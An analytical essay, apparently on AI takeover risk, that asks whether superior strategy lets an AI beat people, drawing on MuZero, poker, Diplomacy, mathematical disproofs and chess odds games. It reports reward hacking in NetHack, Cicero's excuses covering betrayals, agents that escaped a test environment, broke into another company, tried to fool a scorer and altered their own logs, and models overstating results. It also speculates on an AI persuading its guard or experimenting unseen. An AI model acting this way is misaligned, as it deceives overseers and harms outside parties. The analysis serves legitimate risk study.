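The function *h* turns what MuZero has observed, such as a board or a screen, into a list of numbers *s*. Given *s* and a possible action *a*, the function *g* predicts the immediate reward *r* and a new list *s′*. The function *f* gives the move probabilities *p* and the estimated value *v*, as AlphaZero's network does. MuZero applies *g* repeatedly to look several moves ahead.

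In training, MuZero takes a stretch of actual play, feeds the next five actions through *g*, and adjusts all three functions to better predict the rewards that followed, the results and the moves that the search preferred. *g*'s output *s* doesn't have to resemble a board, because MuZero only has to predict what matters for choosing an action.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. In Go, it played as well with its learned model as with an exact simulator, even in searches of ten seconds a move, about a hundred times longer than those in training. MuZero also played 57 Atari video games and beat the previous best program at 42 of them. So a program can plan at a superhuman level without being given a simulator.

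MuZero still had most of the other advantages in the table. In board games, DeepMind told it which moves were legal in the current position. The games ran on computers that applied the true rules every time, and each had a definite score. MuZero practised on about 20 billion frames of each Atari game, or more than ten years of play at normal speed. A version designed to learn from less experience used about 39 days of play per game, and its median score was still roughly seven times that of human testers.

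The learned model was also more accurate in some situations than others. In the Atari games, longer searches helped much less than in Go, and the benefit levelled off at about 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspected that errors in the model caused this. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that the model is unreliable for evaluating ways of playing that it wasn't trained on. MuZero's policy partly makes up for this by steering the search towards actions for which the model is more accurate.

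This weakness matters a great deal for surprising moves. AlphaGo's search chose move 37 despite its very low prior, and the simulator produced the correct position however odd the move was. A learned model is likely to be least reliable about odd moves because it has seen few of them. In Go, MuZero's errors evidently became small with enough practice, since it played as well as AlphaZero. An AI planning something nobody had tried could not get that practice.

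Errors also become more dangerous as a planner considers more options. Suppose an AI is choosing among plans that each have a 20% chance of success, and its estimates of those chances have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

| Plans considered | Average estimate for the best-looking plan | Its true chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 20% |
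| 1,000,000 | 69% | 20% |

The plan that looks best tends to be one the planner has overrated, an effect decision analysts call the optimiser's curse. Some plans would still be better than others, so a wide search would help, but the planner would be overconfident unless it corrected for the effect or tested its plans. The problem disappears if the planner has an exact simulator.

### Hidden information and broad knowledge

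Other programs have played well without a full view of the game. In January 2017, Libratus, a program that Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, finished $1.7 million ahead of four professional poker players after 20 days. Early in 2018, Quanta Magazine still cited StarCraft II, a war game in which players see only the areas near their own forces, as a game that AI couldn't win against top humans. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached grandmaster level at it the following year.

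In *Domain-Level Explainability* (2020), Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues argue from such games that people should expect superhuman strategies in real applications too. Their best example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players at Dota 2, a team game with hidden information. A match can last 80,000 turns, and each turn can offer up to 170,000 possible actions. One professional who lost to the program said, "It did things that we had never seen anybody else do". Andrulis and colleagues concede that nobody can guarantee such results for any particular problem, and that representative tests in the real world are often impossible.

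Their argument shows that surprising strategies don't depend on the simplicity of Go. But Dota 2 is a computer program, so OpenAI could run it as often as it liked and always knew who had won. Each of these systems lacked one or two of the advantages in the table but had the rest.

The broad knowledge that language models gain from enormous amounts of text can partly replace a list of moves, a simulator and a scoring rule. If a manager asks how a company could win back lost customers, a model can suggest actions that nobody has listed, predict how customers and competitors might react, and assess whether the result would count as a success. Researchers have also had language models write a game's rules as a program that an ordinary tree search can use, even for games with hidden cards.

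A language model's knowledge comes largely from people, so it should be most reliable about the kinds of things people have tried and written about. It resembles the AlphaGo network that imitated human players, which needed the search and an exact simulator before it could contribute to a move like 37. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check a model's answer, which provides part of what the search and simulator gave AlphaGo, but there is no comparable check on a plan to win an election.

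Wide reading can produce surprises even without new facts. Du Sautoy thinks combinational creativity might suit AI well, and language models are trained on a wider range of text than any person has read. A plan that combined well-known facts from chemistry, contract law and shipping could surprise an expert in each of those fields. This is probably the easiest way to turn existing knowledge into an unforeseen plan, and it has little to do with AlphaGo's method.

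### The air conditioner

Yudkowsky answers the objection by arguing that surprises should be larger where people don't know all the rules. He expects "even more magic" from a capable AI there than in Go.

In his air-conditioner example, the person from the eleventh century has enough computing power to consider a vast number of ways to cool a house, but only eleventh-century knowledge with which to judge them. Evaporating water indoors might seem promising because sweat cools the body. The diagram of an air conditioner would look stupid. The machine compresses a vapour, which heats it, and then releases that heat outdoors until the vapour becomes liquid. The liquid moves to a lower pressure, where it evaporates at a low temperature and absorbs heat from the indoor air. Someone who doesn't know how pressure affects heat has no reason to expect this process to cool a house.

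An opponent who knows more physics is a real danger, but Go can't illustrate it because both players know all the rules. In this story, however, the person with enormous powers of search is the one who fails. Anyone who relies on eleventh-century physics will give the air conditioner a low estimated value, no matter how many other designs they consider. An AI that relied on the same physics would reject the diagram too.

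People can build air conditioners today because they inherited the results of a long series of experiments. Robert Boyle published his law relating the pressure and volume of a gas in 1662. William Cullen made a little ice in the mid-1700s by evaporating ether at low pressure. Jacob Perkins patented a refrigerator that compressed and evaporated a fluid in 1834, and Willis Carrier designed the first modern air conditioner in 1902.

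An AI can't build a plan on a law of nature it doesn't know, so ignorance limits the AI as well as its opponents. The law gives the AI an advantage only if the AI learns it before people do. So when the rules are poorly known, whoever learns faster has the advantage. That may well be the more capable side, but learning about the world takes instruments, materials and time as well as intelligence, and people currently control most of the laboratories.

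A defender of Yudkowsky's argument could reply that slow thinking accounted for much of those 240 years. People in Southeast Asia lit tinder with fire pistons, which heat air by compressing it, long before physicists explained the effect. A much better reasoner might have worked out how to build a refrigerator from the fire piston with far fewer experiments than people needed.

The history of physics supports both sides. In 1859, Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was drifting slightly more than Newton's theory predicted. Albert Einstein explained the difference in 1915, so the evidence had been available for 56 years before anyone found the right idea. Newton had no measurements precise enough to reveal the drift, so however clever he was, he had no good reason to prefer Einstein's theory to his own.

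Yudkowsky's other example, the brain of a person guarding an AI, is more worrying than the air conditioner in one respect. An AI wouldn't need to understand neurons to persuade a guard, any more than a fraudster does. It would need to know how people respond to what they are told, and people have already recorded plenty of evidence of that.

### Learning what people do not know

The objection thus depends on whether an AI could learn useful patterns that people don't know, how fast, and whether anyone would notice. The answers probably differ a lot between subjects.

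An AI learns fastest and least visibly when the evidence it needs has already been recorded, because it could then find patterns by computation alone. DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, learned to predict the shapes of proteins from structures that biologists had already measured. From outside, such work would look like any other use of a data centre. Nobody can know in advance how many useful patterns people have missed in their records, so the best evidence will be how often AI systems find them.

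The fixed-search-space objection is weakest for software. An AI with a copy of a program has an exact simulator of it. The AI can attack the copy in private any number of times and see at once whether an attack has worked. But it may not be able to see the real target, which could have different settings or a human watching it.

Experiments on people are slower, although an AI that talks to millions of users could compare their reactions to different wording without appearing to run an experiment. Some reactions take seconds, but a political campaign's effects may take months to appear, and no two campaigns begin under the same conditions.

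Chemistry and biology are harder to practise in secret. Cells grow at their own speed, and someone has to buy the materials and run the equipment. Better reasoning could reduce the number of experiments an AI needs, but a plan based on an effect nobody has observed would almost always still need some.

An AI planning against people would face a trade-off that AlphaGo never did. Any test it ran in the world could alert someone, but if it skipped testing, it would have to rely on its own estimates, and the plan that looked best out of a million could easily be a mistake.

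## Have AI systems found unforeseen strategies outside board games?

AI systems have surprised experts in poker, negotiation, laboratory work and pure mathematics, usually without some of the advantages they have in Go. How far each case supports the argument from surprise depends on whether the options were fixed in advance, whether a computer could check success, whether experts really failed to foresee the strategy, and whether they understood it afterwards.

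### Hidden cards and broken alliances

Libratus's most surprising strategy in its 2017 match against poker professionals was the overbet, a bet much larger than the money already in the pot. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, Noam Brown recalled that a professional would usually bet between $25 and $100 into a $100 pot. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000, and opponents with the second-best possible hand would sit for five minutes wondering whether to call.

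Some arithmetic shows why the bet is so awkward to face. A player who calls a bet of B into a pot of P risks B to win P + B, so calling breaks even when the chance that the bettor is bluffing equals

B / (P + 2B)

The balanced share of bluffs is 33% for a $100 bet into a $100 pot and 49.8% for a $10,000 bet into the same pot. A player can therefore make enormous bets with almost as many bluffs as winning hands, and an opponent who can beat only the bluffs gains nothing on average by calling. The strategy fails if the player bluffs much more or less often, which is why Brown stressed the right balance of hands.

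Overbets were always legal, and the professionals had seen plenty of them, but they ignored the tactic because they associated it with bad players who bet everything for no reason. After the match they adopted it, and it became much more common in high-stakes games. During the match, they didn't understand the program's play soon enough to benefit. They lost even though Brown's team gave them a record of every hand the program had held at the end of each day, when a player normally sees perhaps a third of an opponent's hands.

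Diplomacy also has a board, but its players, who control the European powers before the First World War, win largely through alliances. Each turn they negotiate, then reveal their troop movements simultaneously, so anyone can break a promise. In 2022, Meta AI presented Diplodocus, which plays a version without messages, and Cicero, which negotiates in written English. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, described both programs' play to Dharna and colleagues.

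When Diplodocus played Germany, it built mostly fleets instead of the traditional armies and attacked Scandinavia. The fleets could do little to defend Germany, so a French attack from the west would have ruined the plan. Most French players didn't attack, because they didn't see a German navy as a threat.

In another game, Diplodocus played Italy against Zijlstra's Austria. It moved into one of Austria's home territories, which players normally treat as an act of war. It then repeatedly ordered its units to support Zijlstra's. The support had no tactical purpose and looked like an offer of alliance. When Zijlstra began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. These moves look like a planned deception, but they would also fit a program that treated the alliance as its best option until a better one came up.

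Cicero's designers tied its messages to its plans, so it generally didn't lie about what it was going to do. A filter also blocked any message that would damage its position. When Cicero was about to betray an ally, every honest message would have revealed the plan, so the filter blocked them all and the ally heard nothing. On the next turn, Cicero often apologised for not having seen the ally's message in time. Zijlstra presumes it learned this excuse from human players who had gone quiet. Allies often forgave it if it didn't use the excuse on the same person too often.

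Cicero's silences came from two sensible rules that together happened to work as a tactic. The rule about honesty covered plans but not excuses. The rules of Diplomacy limited Cicero's military orders and determined who won, but they did not determine the effects of its messages.

Diplodocus's play was surprising partly because it took gambles that people refuse, which an AI can do without seeing any further ahead than they do. It aimed for the best average result, while experienced players keep a margin of safety. Zijlstra suspects that experts would score better on average if they copied the German opening, but he won't play it in full himself because he hates the thought of throwing away a game he would otherwise do well in.

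### High scores for the wrong thing

Sometimes a system finds a surprising way to earn its score without doing the task. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that Martin Klissarov and his colleagues trained to play NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. Its task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down, and it had an unprecedented success rate of 40%.

The researchers looked at how the agent played and found that it never left the first level. It hunted for a monster called a yellow mould, killed it and ate it, which made the agent's character hallucinate. During a hallucination, the game displays each monster as a different one, chosen at random at every step. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success counted this as success.

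Earlier agents had trained on the same task without finding this loophole. Klissarov's team suspected that their agent explored more thoroughly because they had used a language model's ratings of progress to guide its training. If so, a stronger system may find a flaw that many weaker ones missed in the same test.

An older case involved physical hardware. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported using an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady, repeating signal, in this case at 25,000 cycles a second. The algorithm repeatedly varied its best designs and kept the improvements. Bird and Layzell deliberately left out capacitors, which normally set the frequency. Their scoring formula rewarded a strong signal at the right frequency that stayed steady for two milliseconds, or 50 cycles.

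One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency fluctuating rapidly. Bird and Layzell worked out that it was a radio. The circuit board's tracks acted as an antenna, and the circuit amplified radio waves from computers in the laboratory. Those waves stayed steady just long enough for the circuit to pass the test.

The algorithm could only open and close a fixed set of switches, but nobody had specified everything those switches might do. It used no theory of radio and tested each design on the real board instead of in a simulator, so any physical effect in the room could raise the score. A search can therefore exploit facts its designers never considered, if it can run trials in the real world quickly and with few resources.

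### A fusion reactor and an impossible experiment

DeepMind worked with physicists in Lausanne to train a program to control the magnetic coils of a fusion reactor. The program kept the hot gas inside the reactor stable for two seconds, using coils that engineers had installed for another purpose. The physicists were surprised that this worked, but they asked DeepMind never to do it again because the strain might break the machine. The team then successfully retrained the program without access to those coils.

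The engineers had avoided these coils for a good reason, which they all knew. The strategy was unexpected mainly because nobody had included that reason in the program's score.

The physicist Mario Krenn's program made a real discovery. In 2014, he gave it virtual versions of lasers, crystals and other parts from his laboratory, along with a simulator that calculated what any arrangement of them would do. He wanted new ways to entangle photons, which links measurements of one to measurements of another. A pair of photons could share three linked states, and the program had enough equipment for two pairs, so Krenn assumed that it could produce at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions of entanglement.

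A week later the program found an arrangement with ten. It set up the photons' paths so that nothing determined which of the two crystals had produced them, which added a possibility Krenn hadn't counted. After several days of discussion with his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, he realised that the program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s. Krenn had never heard of it, and nobody had connected it with this kind of entanglement. Krenn and his co-authors could then extend the idea to many other cases by hand.

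This search closely resembled AlphaGo's because it had a fixed list of parts and a simulator to calculate the result of each arrangement. Some scientific problems therefore share these features with Go.

### Two conjectures that turned out to be false

Mathematics has no fixed list of ideas to try, and in 2026 it supplied the strongest examples so far.

In 1946, the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős got more pairs from the grid by using a longer distance that occurs more often. For example, two grid points are √65 apart if they differ by 1 in one direction and 8 in the other, or by 4 and 7, because 1² + 8² and 4² + 7² both equal 65. Away from the edges, every point has 16 others at that distance, compared with four at distance 1.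 Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 puts those pairs exactly one unit apart.

Numbers that are the sum of two squares in more ways do better still. With the best choices, the number of pairs is about

n^(1 + C/log log n)

where C is a constant. Since log log n grows without limit, the exponent gradually falls towards 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above some fixed number greater than 1, and most specialists agreed.

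In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. The company had not built the model specially for mathematics and was trying it on a collection of Erdős's problems. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) give a shorter version of the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. Erdős's grid corresponds to the number system consisting of all *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model used a sequence of richer number systems, whose points lie in spaces of more and more dimensions, and projected a block of those points onto the plane.

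Let *f* measure the number of dimensions. The construction gives at most c^f points, and each has on average at least k^f others at distance 1. Here *c* and *k* are constants greater than 1. The average number of neighbours is therefore at least

k^f = (c^f)^(log k / log c) ≥ n^(log k / log c)

This is a fixed power of *n*, so the exponent for the number of pairs stays above 1 however large *n* becomes. The shorter proof gives an exponent of only about 1 + 6 × 10^−38, but Will Sawin, one of its authors, improved this to 1.014.

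Specialists had not expected the answer or the tools. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, said that to find the proof, a person would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős believed, persist with other number systems, and know enough advanced number theory to recognise that suitable systems exist. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, had thought about the problem a little, but it never occurred to him to look for a counterexample.

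The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman had considered the successful approach, which was missing from Gowers's list, but underrated it. He recalled in the same *Remarks* that he had briefly tried to build a counterexample from number systems. He had thought of letting their dimension grow, but found this "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. Sawin explained that the idea was easy to abandon because replacing Erdős's number system with any single richer one only gives Erdős's result again, so early attempts offer no sign that the choice of system matters.

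Gowers at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, since he could imagine a machine doing that by trying many things and getting lucky, without a major new idea. He suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct it, and suspects a few would have been enough here. But he expects AI to solve problems soon that are harder to explain away. Arul Shankar, another of the nine authors, thought the proof showed that AI models can already have "original ingenious ideas".

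The dispute over the model's depth matters little to the argument from surprise. A system that tries enough unpromising approaches, and knows enough to recognise when one works, can find an answer that experts missed, even if they would have understood it at once.

Mathematicians verified the proof by reading it, and computers later checked most of it. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a version in 14,831 lines of Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, that assumes two earlier results without proving them. Mathematicians also learned techniques from the proof. Bloom, Sawin and others used similar ones to solve another open problem, the sum-product conjecture, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians puzzled over a famous problem for 80 years*.

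Two months after OpenAI's announcement, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture was false. He had used the company's model Claude Fable 5, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. The conjecture concerns maps that move every point of a space using polynomial formulas. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches the space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, two points that start very close together can't land in the same place. The conjecture was that two points then can't land in the same place however far apart they start.

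The counterexample sends each point (x, y, z) to a point with these three coordinates:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who remembers some school algebra can check this.

Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, called the verification extremely quick and wrote that brute force was highly unlikely to find such a map. The Jacobian determinant of a map this complicated could have over a thousand nonconstant terms, all of which cancel here, while three general polynomials of the same degree have only 360 coefficients to adjust. It was unexpected that a solution existed at all and that it was short enough to post online.

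Within a day or so, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, could explain most of it. The map is a disguised way of multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three different linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear expression, so three points land in the same place. The construction also needs a certain curved shape to be equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao could prove that it is, but he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why.

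In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. They report that Alpöge credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question and Fable with work that led to the map.

### Agents on real computer systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into another company's systems. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the future of AI, said the agents had never strayed from OpenAI's goal of doing well on a test of hacking ability. In his view, they had pursued it in the cleverest way they could think of, "which was an unexpected way" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*).

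Later investigations supported Ó hÉigeartaigh's main point but changed the details. Early accounts assumed that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. According to Forlini's August summary in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), METR and Redwood Research, which investigated at OpenAI's request, found that the agents could already produce answers and were trying to learn how to make the automatic scorer accept them. The agents also altered records of their own actions. That is hard to reconcile with Ó hÉigeartaigh's early impression that nothing pointed to deception, although the agents' target was a scoring program.

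OpenAI had removed or reduced some of the models' usual safeguards for the test, and it learned of the break-in about a week late. It found that the agents behaved worst when they had plenty of time to work on a task that might be impossible. Security experts already knew that a capable attacker could break into a company, but OpenAI had not foreseen that its agents would do so to pass a test. The surprise was similar to the one in NetHack, except that these agents could reach other people's computers.

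### Where new ideas have been scarce

AI research is an obvious place to test whether AI systems can invent good strategies in any field. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. They could run experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the human method, achieved 15% and 2% of its improvement, respectively, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they already knew of the human method.

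The comparison is a little harsh on the models, because the human method was one that succeeded out of many ideas tried by many researchers, while each model had a limited budget. Even so, this test counts against the simplest explanation of the successes, because a computer could measure how well each new method worked and the models still didn't find a good one.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) used a test with no automatic score. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, then asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the authors rejected both results. Two papers is a very small sample, and authors may favour their own approach to a question. In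 *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team lists a lack of creativity and judgement among the agents' current limitations.

Claude Fable did better on a narrower task with a fixed measure of success, a contest to train a small image-recognition program as quickly as possible. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that two earlier models mostly made marginal changes, such as shortening the training schedule, while Fable introduced new ideas. Each training run was so short that the organisers could measure every solution 200 times.

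These limits may not last. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities important to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

### What the successes have in common

| Case | Options fixed in advance? | Could a computer check success? | Did experts fail to foresee it? | Did they understand it afterwards? |
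|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus's overbets | Yes | Yes | They knew the tactic but dismissed it | Yes, and they adopted it |
| Diplodocus's fleets and attack on Austria | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, except whether the friendliness was a feint |
| Cicero's silences | Orders, but not messages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NetHack hallucination | Yes | Yes, but the check had a flaw | Yes | Yes |
| Evolved radio | Yes, but not their effects | Yes, but the check had a flaw | Yes | Yes |
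| Fusion coils | Yes | Yes, but the score ignored strain | They had ruled it out | Yes |
| Ten-dimensional entanglement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, after several days |
| Unit distance disproof | No | Yes, given two earlier results | Most did, and one gave up on the idea | Yes |
| Jacobian counterexample | No | Yes | Yes | Nearly all of it |
| July 2026 break-in | No | Yes, with a scorer the agents tried to fool | OpenAI did | Yes |

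Cicero could write anything and the mathematical models could try any idea, yet both produced surprises without a fixed list of options. So the fixed-search-space objection is too strong if it means that AI can be original only when people have listed the possible moves.

Every case in the table has a definite test of success that is easy to apply. In mathematics, a model can also check its own argument step by step without doing anything in the world. Where judging an idea took expensive experiments or an expert's opinion, as in the two studies of AI research, the systems did competent engineering but produced few good ideas of their own. When a test is easy to apply, a system can try thousands of unpromising options and keep the one that works. This also explains the loopholes, since a system that searches for whatever passes the test will also find flaws in the test.

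Experts had often considered the right option and rejected it. Poker players thought overbets were for beginners, and Tsimerman thought growing dimensions would lead nowhere. People preparing for an AI's plans therefore have reason to reconsider ideas they dismissed as impractical, as well as to look for new ones.

The last column probably makes AI's strategies look easier to understand than they are. Dharna and colleagues collected cases that researchers could tell as stories, and a strategy has to make some sense to people before they can tell a story about it. Also, no one has counted how often AI systems searched just as hard and found only strategies people already knew.

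A good new idea from an AI system in a field where every test takes months would be an exception to the pattern. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluation regularly with new models and unpublished papers, which is one way to find out whether that happens.

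## How far can better strategy overcome fewer resources and an unpredictable world?

A plan that surprises everyone can still fail because the planner has too little money, too few machines, or bad luck. An AI trying to take control from people would probably start with far fewer resources than they have. So anyone who argues that an AI could take over through superior strategy has to say how large a deficit strategy can make up.

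### The ceiling on skill

A careful child can draw against any opponent at noughts and crosses. Perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, and the game is small enough for a child to learn perfect play, so a more intelligent opponent can win only if the child makes a mistake. A commenter in the forum discussion *When do brains beat brawn in chess* points out that this is true even of AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power.

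Chess leaves much more room for skill, but the best programs may be close to perfect play. AlphaZero and Stockfish drew most of the games in their longer match, and some people think that today's programs could draw against a perfect player. A comment under *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* suggests looking at noughts and crosses, then chess, then Go, and extrapolating to the world, where there is even more room for strategy, but three games are a short series to extrapolate from. The world also adds chance and hidden information, which can let a weaker side win any single contest.

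The commenter who mentioned AIXI thinks people handle world affairs like a four-year-old who is playing a third game of chess and still forgets the rules. The commenter's evidence is how often people see afterwards that they chose badly. But by then they know things they didn't know when they chose. Mistakes that somebody could have identified from the information available at the time would be better evidence of room for improvement.

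A more direct test would give AI systems of increasing ability the same budget and similar businesses to run. The further profits rose above what the best managers achieve before levelling off, the higher the limit would be on what better strategy can add in business. Because luck affects profits so much, the test would need many companies and several years.

### Playing with pieces missing

Odds games, in which the stronger chess player starts without one or more pieces, are an old way to measure how much skill can make up for a lack of resources. The blogger titotal used them in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* to question the claim that an amateur cannot expect to beat a superior opponent.

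titotal's rating was about 1100, and Stockfish 14's was about 3549. By the Elo formula, titotal would score about one point in 1.3 million games from the normal starting position.

| Missing from Stockfish's side | Material, titotal against Stockfish | titotal's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 39 points to 30 | about 90%, in 10 games |
| Two bishops | 39 to 33 | about 50%, in 4 games |
| Rook | 39 to 34 | about 2%, in some 50 games |

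Against Stockfish, titotal tried to avoid obvious blunders and trade pieces whenever possible. With an extra queen, titotal began with 30% more material. Once both sides had traded all their knights and bishops, titotal led by 27 points to 18, a 50% advantage, and Stockfish had fewer pieces to set traps with. The extra rook helped much less because a rook starts in the corner and usually does little until late in the game. By then Stockfish had won back most of the difference.

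titotal concluded that there is always some gap in resources that intelligence can't overcome. People who caught a hostile AI early might have such an advantage, since the AI would depend on them for electricity and they could fire a missile at its servers. But titotal admitted that the games say very little about how large the real equivalent of a queen would be.

How much a handicap matters also depends on the skill of the player who receives it. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that a knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master, the rank below grandmaster. It is worth about 600 to an 1800 player, since Kaufman, rated about 2400, could give such a player a knight and expect an even match. An 1100 player can give a knight to a 900 player, which makes it worth 200 points. For an average eight-year-old, it is worth perhaps 50, because children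 often lose pieces by accident. If the same is true outside chess, people's advantage in money and machines helps them less the worse they are at using it.

### Programs that expect mistakes

titotal's results depend heavily on the choice of opponent. Stockfish picks its moves as if the other side played as well as it does. When it is a queen down, every move loses against such an opponent, so Stockfish has little reason to prefer a move that a person would probably answer badly. One commenter on the forum copy of titotal's post noticed that in lost endgames Stockfish's king often runs away to put off checkmate, which leaves its other pieces without the king's help and makes the win easier.

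*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) found that at queen odds, a program using AlphaZero's kind of search played better and then worse as it searched longer. As the search continues, the replies it predicts from its opponent move closer to perfect play, so it starts to rate its traps as useless.

Joshi's remedy was to stop improving the opponent's play partway through the search while continuing to improve the program's own. Once the search has examined an opponent's position a set number of times, it stops revising how the opponent plays there and picks the opponent's replies at random, in the proportions it had reached by then.

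Suppose a losing program can either play a quiet move, which gives it a 5% chance of winning, or set a trap, which gives it a 60% chance if the opponent falls for it and 2% otherwise. A long ordinary search evaluates the trap against an opponent who sees it, so the trap scores 2% and the program plays the quiet move. If Joshi's search holds the opponent's replies fixed, with 40% of them falling for the trap, the trap scores 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 2%, or about 25%, and the program sets it.

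| Positions searched for each move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Leela Chess Zero, a free program built on AlphaZero's methods, now has several versions made for odds games, in which it starts with fewer pieces than its opponent. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how the developers trained a network to play without one of its knights, using games against a program that imitates strong human players. Before that, the best record against grandmasters at knight odds and similar time limits was Komodo Dragon's three wins, eight draws and ten losses. The new network won 14 of its 18 games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman.

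*Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports three matches between Leela and Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast chess players. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) covers slower games, and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) reports the largest handicap with a decisive result.

| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Time for each player | Leela's result |
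|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Lenderman | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | Won 14, drew 2, lost 2 |
| Knight | Nakamura | Blitz (a few minutes) | Won the match 14–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Won 7, drew 5, lost 2 |
| Rook | Players rated 1900 to 2463 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Won 18, drew 8, lost 5 |
| Queen, in return for a knight | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Lost the match 14–20 |
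| Queen | Nakamura | Bullet (even faster than blitz) | Drew the match |

Xiong was the only one of the grandmasters and international masters who took up the queen-for-knight challenge to finish ahead at that speed.

Unlike titotal, these programs avoid trading pieces. Sadler, the grandmaster who studied AlphaZero's games, says that when playing at odds, creating tension matters much more than finding the best moves, and that the program often has to make its position even worse to get winning chances. It may, for example, sacrifice a couple of pawns on top of the missing piece. But anyone who exploits an opponent's habits becomes exploitable in turn, according to Lichess, the website where the bots play.

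A later reviewer on the forum wrote that the Leela programs had "severely undermined" titotal's main result, and the numbers support this criticism. *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that in spring 2025, a player needed a Lichess blitz rating of 2767 to break even with the queen-odds bot when it had White, compared with titotal's 1200. But titotal's broader point still holds, since Xiong did win with a big enough advantage.

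A program's strength in an even contest is a poor guide to how well it overcomes a handicap, which matters for an AI facing people. The programs improved greatly once they had a good model of human mistakes, and an AI trained on human writing and behaviour would have plenty of material to build such a model.

Leela also did much better when its opponents had less time. At rook odds, it performed like a player rated 2909 in blitz games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, but like one rated 2321 in Jerusalem, where its opponents had 90 minutes and it still moved at blitz speed. People could likewise lose much of their advantage over an AI if they had to respond to it within minutes. Another commenter on titotal's post noted that chess players take turns, while in the world a fast AI might act a thousand times before anyone responded.

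Even with plenty of time, players had to be very accurate to win. Everyone who beat Leela at rook odds in Jerusalem had an accuracy score of at least 97%, as measured by Stockfish, and some players who scored over 90% lost.

Avoiding defeat was easier. In the discussion under Kaufman's report on Nakamura, a player with a Lichess rating of 2082 posted three blitz games against Leela at rook odds, all drawn. In two of them, the player blocked the position with pawns and then mostly moved the king back and forth, for 125 moves in the longer game. Leela accepts draws fairly readily when its position is bad, so these games may overstate how safe the method is. Still, people defending control they already have might need only a draw.

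### Is an extra queen enough for a grandmaster?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, use chess to argue that superintelligence would not be omnipotent. They estimate that AlphaZero's rating is about 3500 and that a pawn is worth about 200 rating points. Without its queen, AlphaZero should then play at about 1500, and a grandmaster rated 2500 "should reliably crush" it. With that 1,000-point lead, the grandmaster's expected score would be 99.7%.

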